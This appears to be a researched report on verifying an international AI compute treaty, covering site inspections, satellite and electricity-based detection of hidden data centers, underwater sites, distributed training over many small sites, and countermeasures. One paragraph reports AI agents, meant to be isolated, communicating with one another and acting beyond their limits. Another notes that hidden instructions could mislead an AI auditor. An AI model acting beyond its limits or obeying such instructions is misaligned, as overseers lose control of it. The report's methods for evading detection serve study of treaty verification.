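Some checks need almost no judgment. A meter can show that the power is off, and a simple program can check whether a model's hash is on an approved list. Deciding whether a new model belongs on the list and recognizing an unfamiliar kind of work are much harder. Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing something unrelated, such as climate modeling. He would leave some chips unmonitored until someone finds such a way.

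Rerunning a job can confirm that the owner described it accurately, but not that it was harmless. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose to be the hardest violation. For example, a company might truthfully declare that a model is writing software, but the software might be part of a better method for training AI. Every hash would match, so the guardian could object only if it understood what the software was for, and a cleverer rival could make that difficult.

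Random checks are also much worse at finding ideas than at finding training runs. A large training run occupies many chips for a long time, so a random check is fairly likely to catch it. An important idea might take only a few requests to a model. Cankaya's example fleet handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of them contain the crucial step, 11,000 random checks have only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of including any of those 100, and the guardian would still have to recognize that the step was important.

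The rival might not be the data center's owner. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated on their own developer's systems had communicated with one another and acted beyond their limits the month before. An owner unaware of such activity could file an inaccurate declaration in good faith.

Baker and colleagues consider three kinds of auditor. Fixed tests are predictable, but someone has to anticipate what they should look for. Human auditors can follow up on surprises, but they learn secrets in the process. AI auditors could also follow up, and the parties could erase the AIs' memories afterwards. Harack and colleagues let the negotiating states decide whether automated checks are enough or people must make some of the decisions.

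AI auditors have so far done simpler work. Cankaya describes one that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's model Claude. It uses power, temperature and chip activity to judge whether a computer is training a model or running one, and how large the model is. To judge the purpose of the work, an auditor has to read material that the rival wrote, which could contain hidden instructions meant to mislead it. It is unclear whether auditors will improve as fast as the systems they inspect.

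A guardian with poor judgment could gain time by keeping the records and re-examining them when better software became available. A rival would then have to deceive future auditors as well as present ones. But this works only if the guardian discovers the deception before the dangerous system exists. The guardian could also reject any work it didn't understand, much as the draft treaty permits only approved training techniques. That would stop some dangerous research, but also a lot of harmless research.

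### Shutting everything down

Full shutdown is the fallback that requires the least intelligence from the guardian, because it stops every job, including those the guardian doesn't understand. The guardian only has to confirm that the chips have no power, by reading a meter and searching for generators and hidden cables. The meter reading is useful even if the lights and cameras stay on, because they need too little electricity to run thousands of chips.

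A shutdown misses hidden sites. It also leaves saved copies of a partly trained model intact, so a rival could resume training once the power returned.

Baker and colleagues warn that such a pause could have a high economic cost, but they don't estimate it. A rough minimum is the rental value of the idle chips. At $2 per hour for an H100, a price they use in a separate calculation, a one-day shutdown would cost $480,000 at a site with 10,000 of them. Shutting down the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that will exist by the end of 2026 would cost $2.4 billion a day, or nearly $900 billion a year. The true loss would be greater, since the work customers do on rented chips is presumably worth more to them than the rent.

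At that price, false alarms are very expensive. If the guardian closed a site for a day after each day with a failed check, the honest site in the earlier example would be shut for about a fifth of the year. Better judgment would avoid most of those closures, but the guardian would again depend on its ability to tell an innocent fault from a hidden training run.

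## Finding hidden data centers

Checks and shutdowns work only at sites the guardian knows about, so it also has to search for hidden ones.

A rival can keep its calculations secret, but its chips still need electricity, and a data center turns nearly all of that electricity into heat that has to leave the building. The guardian's chance of finding a data center therefore depends largely on its size. The detection floor is the size below which the available methods can't reliably find one.

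### What satellites can see

Three features together distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse or factory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators stands beside it, and a nearby substation connects it to the grid. These features are visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, though seeing the small fans on some chillers requires better than 30 centimeters. But some cooling equipment is indoors, and in China substations often are too.

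Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. The team identifies the equipment, counts the units and calculates:

power of the computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates how much power a data center's computers use from its cooling capacity, allowing for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, it calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Its first result for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building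 of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Construction is easier to notice than operation. The largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to a working data center, and free satellite images are frequent enough to show the land being cleared. Epoch AI found one Amazon site in Mississippi when it knew only the county. It looked for freshly cleared ground, then compared the buildings with an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana. A rival that moves into an existing building avoids the construction stage.

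### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these traces fade as sites get smaller. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The table also shows how long a site of each size, running at 40% utilization, would take to reach the lowest and highest of the strict training limits they compared.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What it resembles | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
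|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many towers or rows of large chillers | Smelters, the biggest cryptocurrency mines | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Factories, paper mills, university campuses | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioners | Millions of businesses | 9.5 months | 790 years |

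A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of its building. The site needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or a medium-sized office. One with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like the packaged units on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, and can take them from the side as well as from above, but the pictures show only the exterior. These flights also need access to the country's airspace, which a government hiding a data center can refuse.

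Because these traces depend on power, the amount of computing a site can do below the detection floor depends on how efficient its chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 946 MW for its computers, or about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. It estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. A 10 MW site could therefore hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's chips, but only about 4,800 with Huawei's. More efficient chips will let a rival do more computing at a site that is no easier to find.

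### How well established is the 10 MW limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. The direct evidence comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify satellite images that show data centers. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

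Four sites is a small sample. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be well below 10 MW. A perfect score above 10 MW doesn't prove that the method always works there either, because a classifier that found 30 out of 30 sites could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 90%.

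Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their argument about cooling equipment independently supports a limit near 10 MW, since cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. But there are exceptions among larger sites, such as Amazon's standard data center, which Epoch AI reports can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

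People who search for data centers mostly look for larger ones. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers. Its report cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside. The Federation agrees that satellite images can't show chips, but thinks they can give a rough idea of a site's capacity. In case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, it found that official announcements did not always match what was at the site, so a guardian would need its own images even of declared sites.

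### Epoch AI's survey

The largest public search for AI data centers has expanded quickly. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of that compute, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports. It has since reached 96 sites, which can together draw 19.6 GW, more than New York City's peak demand.

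As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that it has located 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, Epoch has yet to locate about 27 million of them, with a range of 10 million to 35 million.

Most of those chips are probably in places that nobody is hiding, since the survey prioritizes the biggest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. A guardian with legal powers could find many of the missing sites by asking their owners. But Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute, and that some are too obscure to appear in any news report or database.

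The survey also shows that finding data centers depends heavily on how much information is public locally. The team usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news story or a database before looking for it in satellite images, and then gets many of the details from American permits. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China. It attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

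### Electricity as a trace and a lever

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load stays fairly flat. A guardian with access to electricity companies' records could look for customers with large, steady loads. A 10 MW minimum would keep the list manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least that size worldwide. The list would also include other steady users, such as chemical plants and the 137 cryptocurrency mines identified in the United States.

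At 100 kW the list would include millions of ordinary customers, such as shops with large refrigerators. The size and steadiness of its load would not distinguish a hidden site from the others.

A guardian with authority over the grid could also refuse any new connection above 5 MW until inspectors had visited the site. It could apply the same rule to large substation transformers, and to gas turbines for sites that generate their own power.

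Controlling only the grid would not be enough. Colossus 2, for example, draws power from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 km away, across the state border in Mississippi. SpaceXAI began running trailer-mounted turbines there in late 2025 and had 69 by August 2026, with a combined capacity of nearly 1.8 GW. A rival with enough money could do the same unless the guardian also controlled turbines and fuel.

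The pollution from those turbines was also detectable from space. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument that measures air pollution over North America every hour, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. By averaging two weeks of measurements at a time and correcting for wind, they first detected the plant's plume in December 2025, at about 530 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Emissions averaged 870 kg an hour after February 2026.

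That was 19 times the amount expected under the plant's permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. The satellite could detect the plume only because most of the turbines lacked those controls. At the permitted level, the analysis would have detected nothing, even though the data center is one of the world's largest. Gauld and colleagues estimate that the uncontrolled turbines emitted 0.93 grams per hour for each kilowatt of capacity. At that rate, a 100 MW plant would emit about 93 kg an hour, less than half the margin of error on the first detection.

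Electricity also gives the guardian almost no control over a 100 kW data center. Inspecting every customer that size would take an enormous number of inspectors, and cutting them all off would shut hospitals and food stores.

### Combining several methods

A guardian would use more than images and meters. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests watching purchases of the equipment used to build and run data centers, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records. Informants may reveal a site too. If method *i* finds a site with probability pᵢ, and the methods succeed or fail independently, then:

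chance that at least one method finds the site = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms after it. Suppose satellites have a 60% chance of finding a site, electricity records 50% and equipment purchases 40%. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6), or 88%.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, because a site that looks ordinary may still have a suspicious meter reading. This assumption is reasonable if nobody is trying to hide the site, but a careful rival would choose a site with every detection method in mind.

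Suppose 30% of hidden sites are beyond the reach of all three methods, and the rest are easier to find, so each method's overall success rate is unchanged. The chance that at least one method finds a given site then falls from 88% to 69%, and improving the three methods could never raise it above 70%. The guardian would gain more from a mediocre fourth method that worked on the unreachable sites than from improving the other three.

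Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery can help detect underground facilities, but they have to be close by, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Intercepting communications is less promising because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the site.

### Innocent buildings

Searching for hidden data centers produces false alarms, just as checking chip transfers does. Suppose a million buildings are about the right size and 20 of them contain hidden data centers. Each search method independently flags 95% of those 20 and 1% of the rest.

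| When the guardian sends inspectors | Hidden sites visited | Innocent buildings visited |
|---|---|---|
| One method flags the building | 19 | 10,000 |
| Either of two methods flags it | 20 | 19,900 |
| Both of two methods flag it | 18 | 100 |
| All three methods flag it | 17 | 1 |

With a single detection method, only about one in 530 flagged buildings contains a hidden data center. A site with 1,000 H100s needs 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Checking all the flagged buildings in that time would take about 1,200 inspection teams, if each team can visit two buildings a week.

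Requiring two methods to flag a site removes 99% of the false alarms and misses only one more hidden site. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an ordinary building can trigger false alarms in several methods for the same reason. A cold-storage warehouse has large rooftop chillers and uses power steadily day and night, so it would look suspicious in both the images and the meter readings.

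The same detector works much better on large sites. If only 3,000 places in the world had a steady load of around 10 MW, one method would wrongly flag about 30 of them, and a few teams could visit them all.

### Data centers under the sea

The most detailed study of a particular hiding place is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). It considers a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150–200 MW and an estimated 75 to 100 sealed containers spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Powering and cooling the site would both be feasible, since undersea cables already carry much more electricity and seawater is an excellent coolant.

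Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a data center underwater. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about one-eighth of the rate on land. But that project used no AI chips, and nobody could fix a broken server until the whole container came up. Large training runs need constant attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. A state could compensate by installing a lot of spare equipment, but that would take a great deal of money and time.

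An underwater site would be hard to detect once it was running. Teague and colleagues estimate how much its heat would warm the water:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of the mixed layer)

Releasing 200 MW of heat into a current of 0.17 meters per second, across a width of 100 meters and a depth of 10 meters, would warm the water by about 0.3°C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C, so a satellite probably wouldn't detect the change. In calm water, the rise could exceed 2°C.

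Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 km away. The microphones would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency, so someone would still have to examine the seabed with sonar.

Building the site would attract much more attention. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the required power cables. The containers need the kind of pressure-resistant hull that submarine builders make, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Ships would also have to return regularly for maintenance.

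Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites much less likely than the alternatives on land. Technicians could easily reach the machines in a converted mine, or in a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would also look normal. Both kinds of site may be easier to detect than an underwater one once built, but they are harder to spot during construction.

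### When the rival is trying to hide

The 10 MW limit applies to sites that nobody has deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Concealment could therefore raise the detection limit by as much as a factor of ten. The estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, and they describe the uncertainty as large.

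Even under the most permissive training limit, a tenfold increase would cut the time the guardian has to find the site from eight years to 9.5 months. The guardian would also be using methods that the site's builders had prepared for.

Chips could also be hidden inside a declared data center, where heavy power use and cooling are already normal. Hidden chips drawing ten megawatts would use about 1% as much power as the computers at Colossus 2, far too little to detect with a cooling estimate that may be off by 40%. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes that inspectors compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms, as they do at nuclear sites. This works only at sites the inspectors can enter.

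Because covert data centers may be very hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, while still watching for hidden sites. They also expect that rivals will be able to link many sites to work as one, which would let each site be smaller.

### What an AI guardian could add

Satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, imaging all the world's land outside Antarctica once would cost about $2 billion. A guardian backed by the major powers could afford that several times a year. An AI could examine every building in those images, which people couldn't do, and compare each one with older pictures. A rival that disguised its site today could not alter the images satellites had already taken of its construction.

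An AI could also compare the images with the purchase and electricity records it used to track chips. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining scattered records to find rogue data centers, in a system modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering systems, and says this would probably take many people and a lot of money. An AI guardian might notice a mine whose electricity use was rising while its ore shipments were falling, or a warehouse with new chillers but no refrigerated trucks. Such comparisons could remove many innocent buildings from the list before inspectors set out.

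Governments could falsify or withhold electricity and trade records, but satellites can collect images without their permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images as especially promising for finding concealed sites.

It would also be hard to know how well the guardian could find hidden data centers. Developers would have to train it largely on data centers that nobody had tried to hide, and success with those would be little evidence that it could find hidden ones. Governments could test it by secretly building a few sites and counting how many it found, though a real rival might hide its site better.

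## Training spread over many small sites

A rival that can't hide one large data center might link many small ones instead. In distributed training, chips at separate sites train a single model over ordinary network links, and each site can be far below the detection floor. The draft treaty counts such sites as one group, but inspectors can apply that rule only if they know the sites are connected.

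### Why training usually happens in one place

A single H100 would take more than two centuries to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different parts of the data. After every step, which may take less than a second, the groups average the weight changes they have computed, so the copies stay identical.

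Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) put the usual speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same machine and tens of gigabytes per second between machines in the same data center. They calculate that one exchange would take tens of minutes over a home connection that sends a few hundred megabits per second, so the chips would sit idle almost all the time. One slow or broken machine would also hold up all the others, because no group can start the next step until every group has finished the previous one.

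### Working apart and exchanging summaries

Low-communication training lets the sites work separately for longer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a summary of how its weights have changed. The sites average these summaries, update their copies and carry on. They can also compress the summaries heavily, because later exchanges can make up for what earlier ones left out. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose sites exchanged summaries every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Together, the two reduced the data sent by a factor of more than 4,000.

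The disadvantage is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work.

Google researchers have also reduced the time chips spend waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues use a central program that merges updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them, and groups that drop out can rejoin later. With eight groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the results matched those of ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The method also worked with two generations of chips in the same run. A rival using it could therefore keep training after losing some sites, and could combine whatever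 chips it managed to get.

AI companies have their own reasons to develop methods for training across many sites. According to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026), the largest groups of chips are outgrowing single data centers, and companies are developing special networks to connect regions. Those networks are much faster than a home connection, but better ways of coordinating distant chips could also help a rival.

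### A model of a hidden run

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what a hidden network of small sites could do. It tests whether a rival could defeat the limits in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works. It assumes that each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, and that the guardian is actively looking for them.

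Rahman gives the rival up to 740 days. The limit comes from an argument that if progress is fast, a very long training run is a mistake, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first:

longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ ln(hardware growth × software growth × spending growth)

At recent yearly growth multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed these to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, it would be about two years. A guardian that slows AI progress therefore gives a hidden project more time before its work becomes obsolete, though a longer project also gives the guardian more time to find it.

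The next step is to work out how much of the sites' computing would be useful. Rahman multiplies the operations they perform by an efficiency factor:

efficiency = exchange factor × compression factor × averaging factor × splitting factor

Each factor is the fraction of the work that remains after one kind of loss:

- The exchange factor covers the loss from training for many steps between exchanges. It is usually 0.90 to 0.98.
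- The compression factor covers the errors that compressed summaries introduce. Rahman uses 0.99, based on the Covenant run.
- The averaging factor covers the loss from combining copies that have learned from different data. Rahman compares this to two people walking down parallel valleys, whose average position could be on the hill between them. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is the main loss in most of the cases.
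- The splitting factor applies only if the model is too large for one site and several sites each hold part of it. They then have to exchange intermediate results in compressed form, which adds errors.

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the combined efficiency is about 0.37, so the sites have to perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match what a single site could do with 10²⁵.

Even that overstates the quality of the resulting model. For any amount of compute, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of training data. A small site doesn't have enough memory for a large model, so the rival trains a small model on far too much data. Rahman's quality-adjusted compute is the amount a well-planned run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model.

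The table gives the cheapest network Rahman found for each target. The fourth column adds the number of H100s that one site would need to reach the target in 740 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

| Target FLOP | Small sites | Chips in total | Chips needed at one site | Hardware cost of the small sites | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 | 20 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
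| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 | 198 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate for GPT-4) | 101 | 1,616 | 415 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 | 1,976 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The cheapest case, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, needs only two sites to beat the 740-day deadline, because a single site with the 16 chips that the treaty allows would take about two and a half years. At 10²⁵ FLOP, spreading the work out costs about three times as much as using one site, which a wealthy rival could easily afford.

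At 10²⁶ FLOP, the rival needs 38 times as many chips as it would at one site, apparently because each copy of the model is split between two sites and the slow link leaves the chips waiting for data most of the time. After spending $3.8 billion, it gets a model only as good as one that a single site could train with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for moderately overtrained models, because developers often choose small models that are cheaper to run. But this model is well beyond moderately overtrained, since it trains on 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

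### How far to trust the numbers

Rahman fitted the main losses to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. The largest cases extend those results to models at least ten times as big and to thousands of copies. If splitting a model causes larger errors than Rahman expects, quality-adjusted compute in a network of 2,000 sites could be about half the estimate. The conclusion that small sites can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP is much more reliable than the figures for 10²⁶ FLOP.

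Some assumptions favor the rival. One is that it has all the training data it needs, which at the top of the table means tens of trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), more than anyone has collected from the open web. Another is that it stays hidden for two years, though Rahman finds that six months would still be enough to exceed the legal limits.

Other assumptions may be too pessimistic. Rahman originally assumed the sites could compress their summaries 16-fold, but raised the figure to 150-fold after Covenant achieved 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality.

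The 16-chip limit applies to a guardian that can find every group of chips above that size, but satellites may miss sites with up to 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a rival with ten sites of that size that lost half of its work to coordination would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 months, compared with eight years for one such site. Distributed training therefore makes the detection floor a more serious problem, even under the most permissive of the proposed training limits.

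### Real runs so far

Covenant-72B is the largest run of this type that Rahman found. Its sites trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. A program tested participants' contributions and rejected bad ones. Lidin and colleagues compared the result with Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size from 2023 that was trained on nearly twice as much data in an ordinary data center. Covenant scored higher on two of seven tests and lower on the other five. One of the two was a broad exam of academic knowledge, on which it scored 67.1% and Llama scored 65.6%.

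That is an impressive result for chips connected by the internet, but the run used only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released about seven months earlier, used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 140 times as much. The largest centralized runs of March 2026 may have used even more.

Covenant's sites were also large enough that the treaty would require them to be declared. Each participant was supposed to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the training method, there were at most 20 copies of the model. The run is good evidence that a few dozen medium-sized sites could work together, but not that thousands of small ones could.

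Agora, whose results came out in July 2026, used much smaller machines. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, mostly using consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system achieved 63% of the efficiency of ordinary training on H100s, and Avraham and colleagues report that the model came close to one trained centrally.

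The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP for Agora, or roughly 1/2,600 of the estimate for GPT-5. At the same pace, Agora would have needed more than four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the run exceeded the 10²² FLOP at which the treaty requires approval, and most of its contributors' machines were too small to be declared under the treaty's rules. A registry of data center chips would not list consumer graphics cards either.

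An ordinary training run of modest size still uses far more compute than either. In August 2026, the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Hall expected the main training to take about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned total compute at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times Covenant's and about a hundred times Agora's. The run uses 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each, together equivalent to about 1,800 H100s.

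At 1 kW per H100-equivalent, Marin's hardware would need only about 2 MW. A rival who could hide one site of that size would have little reason to manage hundreds of tiny ones, so spreading the work very thinly makes sense only if the guardian is already good at finding medium-sized sites.

### Countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden people who aren't doing anything wrong.

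| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory at undeclared sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

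Limiting a rival's connections to 10 megabits per second would raise its cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, so the guardian would have to slow almost everyone's internet. Checking every fast connection isn't practical, and a rival with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at each site can easily afford a fast connection.

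Monitoring internet traffic is even less promising. Most of it is encrypted, so the guardian can see only how much data is moving and where it goes. In Rahman's model, a site in a 10²⁵ FLOP run sends less than 40 megabits per second, which is within the range of an ordinary household.

A registry of chips is much more useful, because a dispersed project needs more chips. Going from 198 chips to 544 at 10²⁵ FLOP means finding more sellers, moving more hardware and leaving more records. But 544 is less than a thousandth of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled to China, and even the 75,296 chips in the largest case are only 11%. The registry therefore has to be very accurate for the extra chips to reveal a project. Older chips also weaken the registry, because a rival could use the methods developed by Douillard and colleagues to combine them with registered ones.

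The memory limit would close a gap in the draft treaty, which defines a group of chips only by its speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s, so they can train a much larger model. Rahman would require anyone with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory to declare it. That would reduce the largest model that fits at an undeclared site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The rival would need around five times as many sites for equal quality, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the limit, and inspectors could enforce the limit without knowing anything about the training.

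A project with more sites also employs more people who might talk. Suppose that the guardian has a 1% chance per year of discovering each site through a worker, a supplier or an inspection, independently of the others. Over two years, the chance that it discovers at least one site is 4% for a project with two sites, 50% for one with 34, and almost 100% for one with 4,706. Rahman suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which pays them 10–30% of the resulting penalty. Such rewards would work poorly against a state that could threaten its workers and keep them from contacting anyone abroad.

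Finding one site doesn't necessarily expose the rest or stop the run. In tests by Avraham and colleagues on a 1-billion-parameter model, training suffered only when participation in the exchanges fell below about 85%, and it recovered after the system removed the failing machines. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) found in small simulations that quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

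A captured site may not contain the whole model either. Each Agora worker held only one of seven parts. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the parts regularly so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. In the paper's tests, repairing a mismatched model by further training took at least 60% as much data as training from scratch. The method is meant to stop participants from stealing the model, but it would also make it harder for inspectors to find out what a captured project had built.

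Rahman also recommends looking for suspicious purchases. These would be easier to notice at $441 million, the estimated hardware cost of matching Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, than at $1.6 million. No single one of these measures would stop a determined state. Rahman expects a combination to make even a state's project detectable, but nobody has tested such a combination against a real hidden network.

### A smarter guardian or a better-informed one?

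Most of what the guardian lacks here is information. It doesn't know who has the chips, how much memory they have or which buildings they are in, and greater intelligence can't supply records nobody kept. A smarter guardian might, however, recognize linked sites by comparing the timing of traffic on many connections. Rahman thinks this needs more research, but that the problem seems to favor the rival.

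Intelligence would help more in anticipating new training methods. The treaty failed to account for memory, and Rahman's first estimate of compression was too low by a factor of nine. Published research exposed both mistakes, but a rival with a better method would have strong reason to keep it secret.

A guardian could avoid having to predict those methods by assuming that they will be perfect. Even a perfect method could only raise the efficiency factor to 1 and remove the delays, because linked chips can't perform more operations than they could in one place. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years, the guardian should therefore worry about 2,000 missing H100s rather than 75,000. To be sure of noticing them from the chip count alone, it would have to account for all but one in 25,000 of the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents.

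## How the compute a rival needs falls over time

Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a compute limit that is strict enough today could be too loose in two years, even if the guardian keeps all its chips.

### The crossing date

If methods improve at a steady rate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

Here C₀ is the compute needed today, and g is the factor by which the need falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gave the best-known early estimate of g. It found that the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three.

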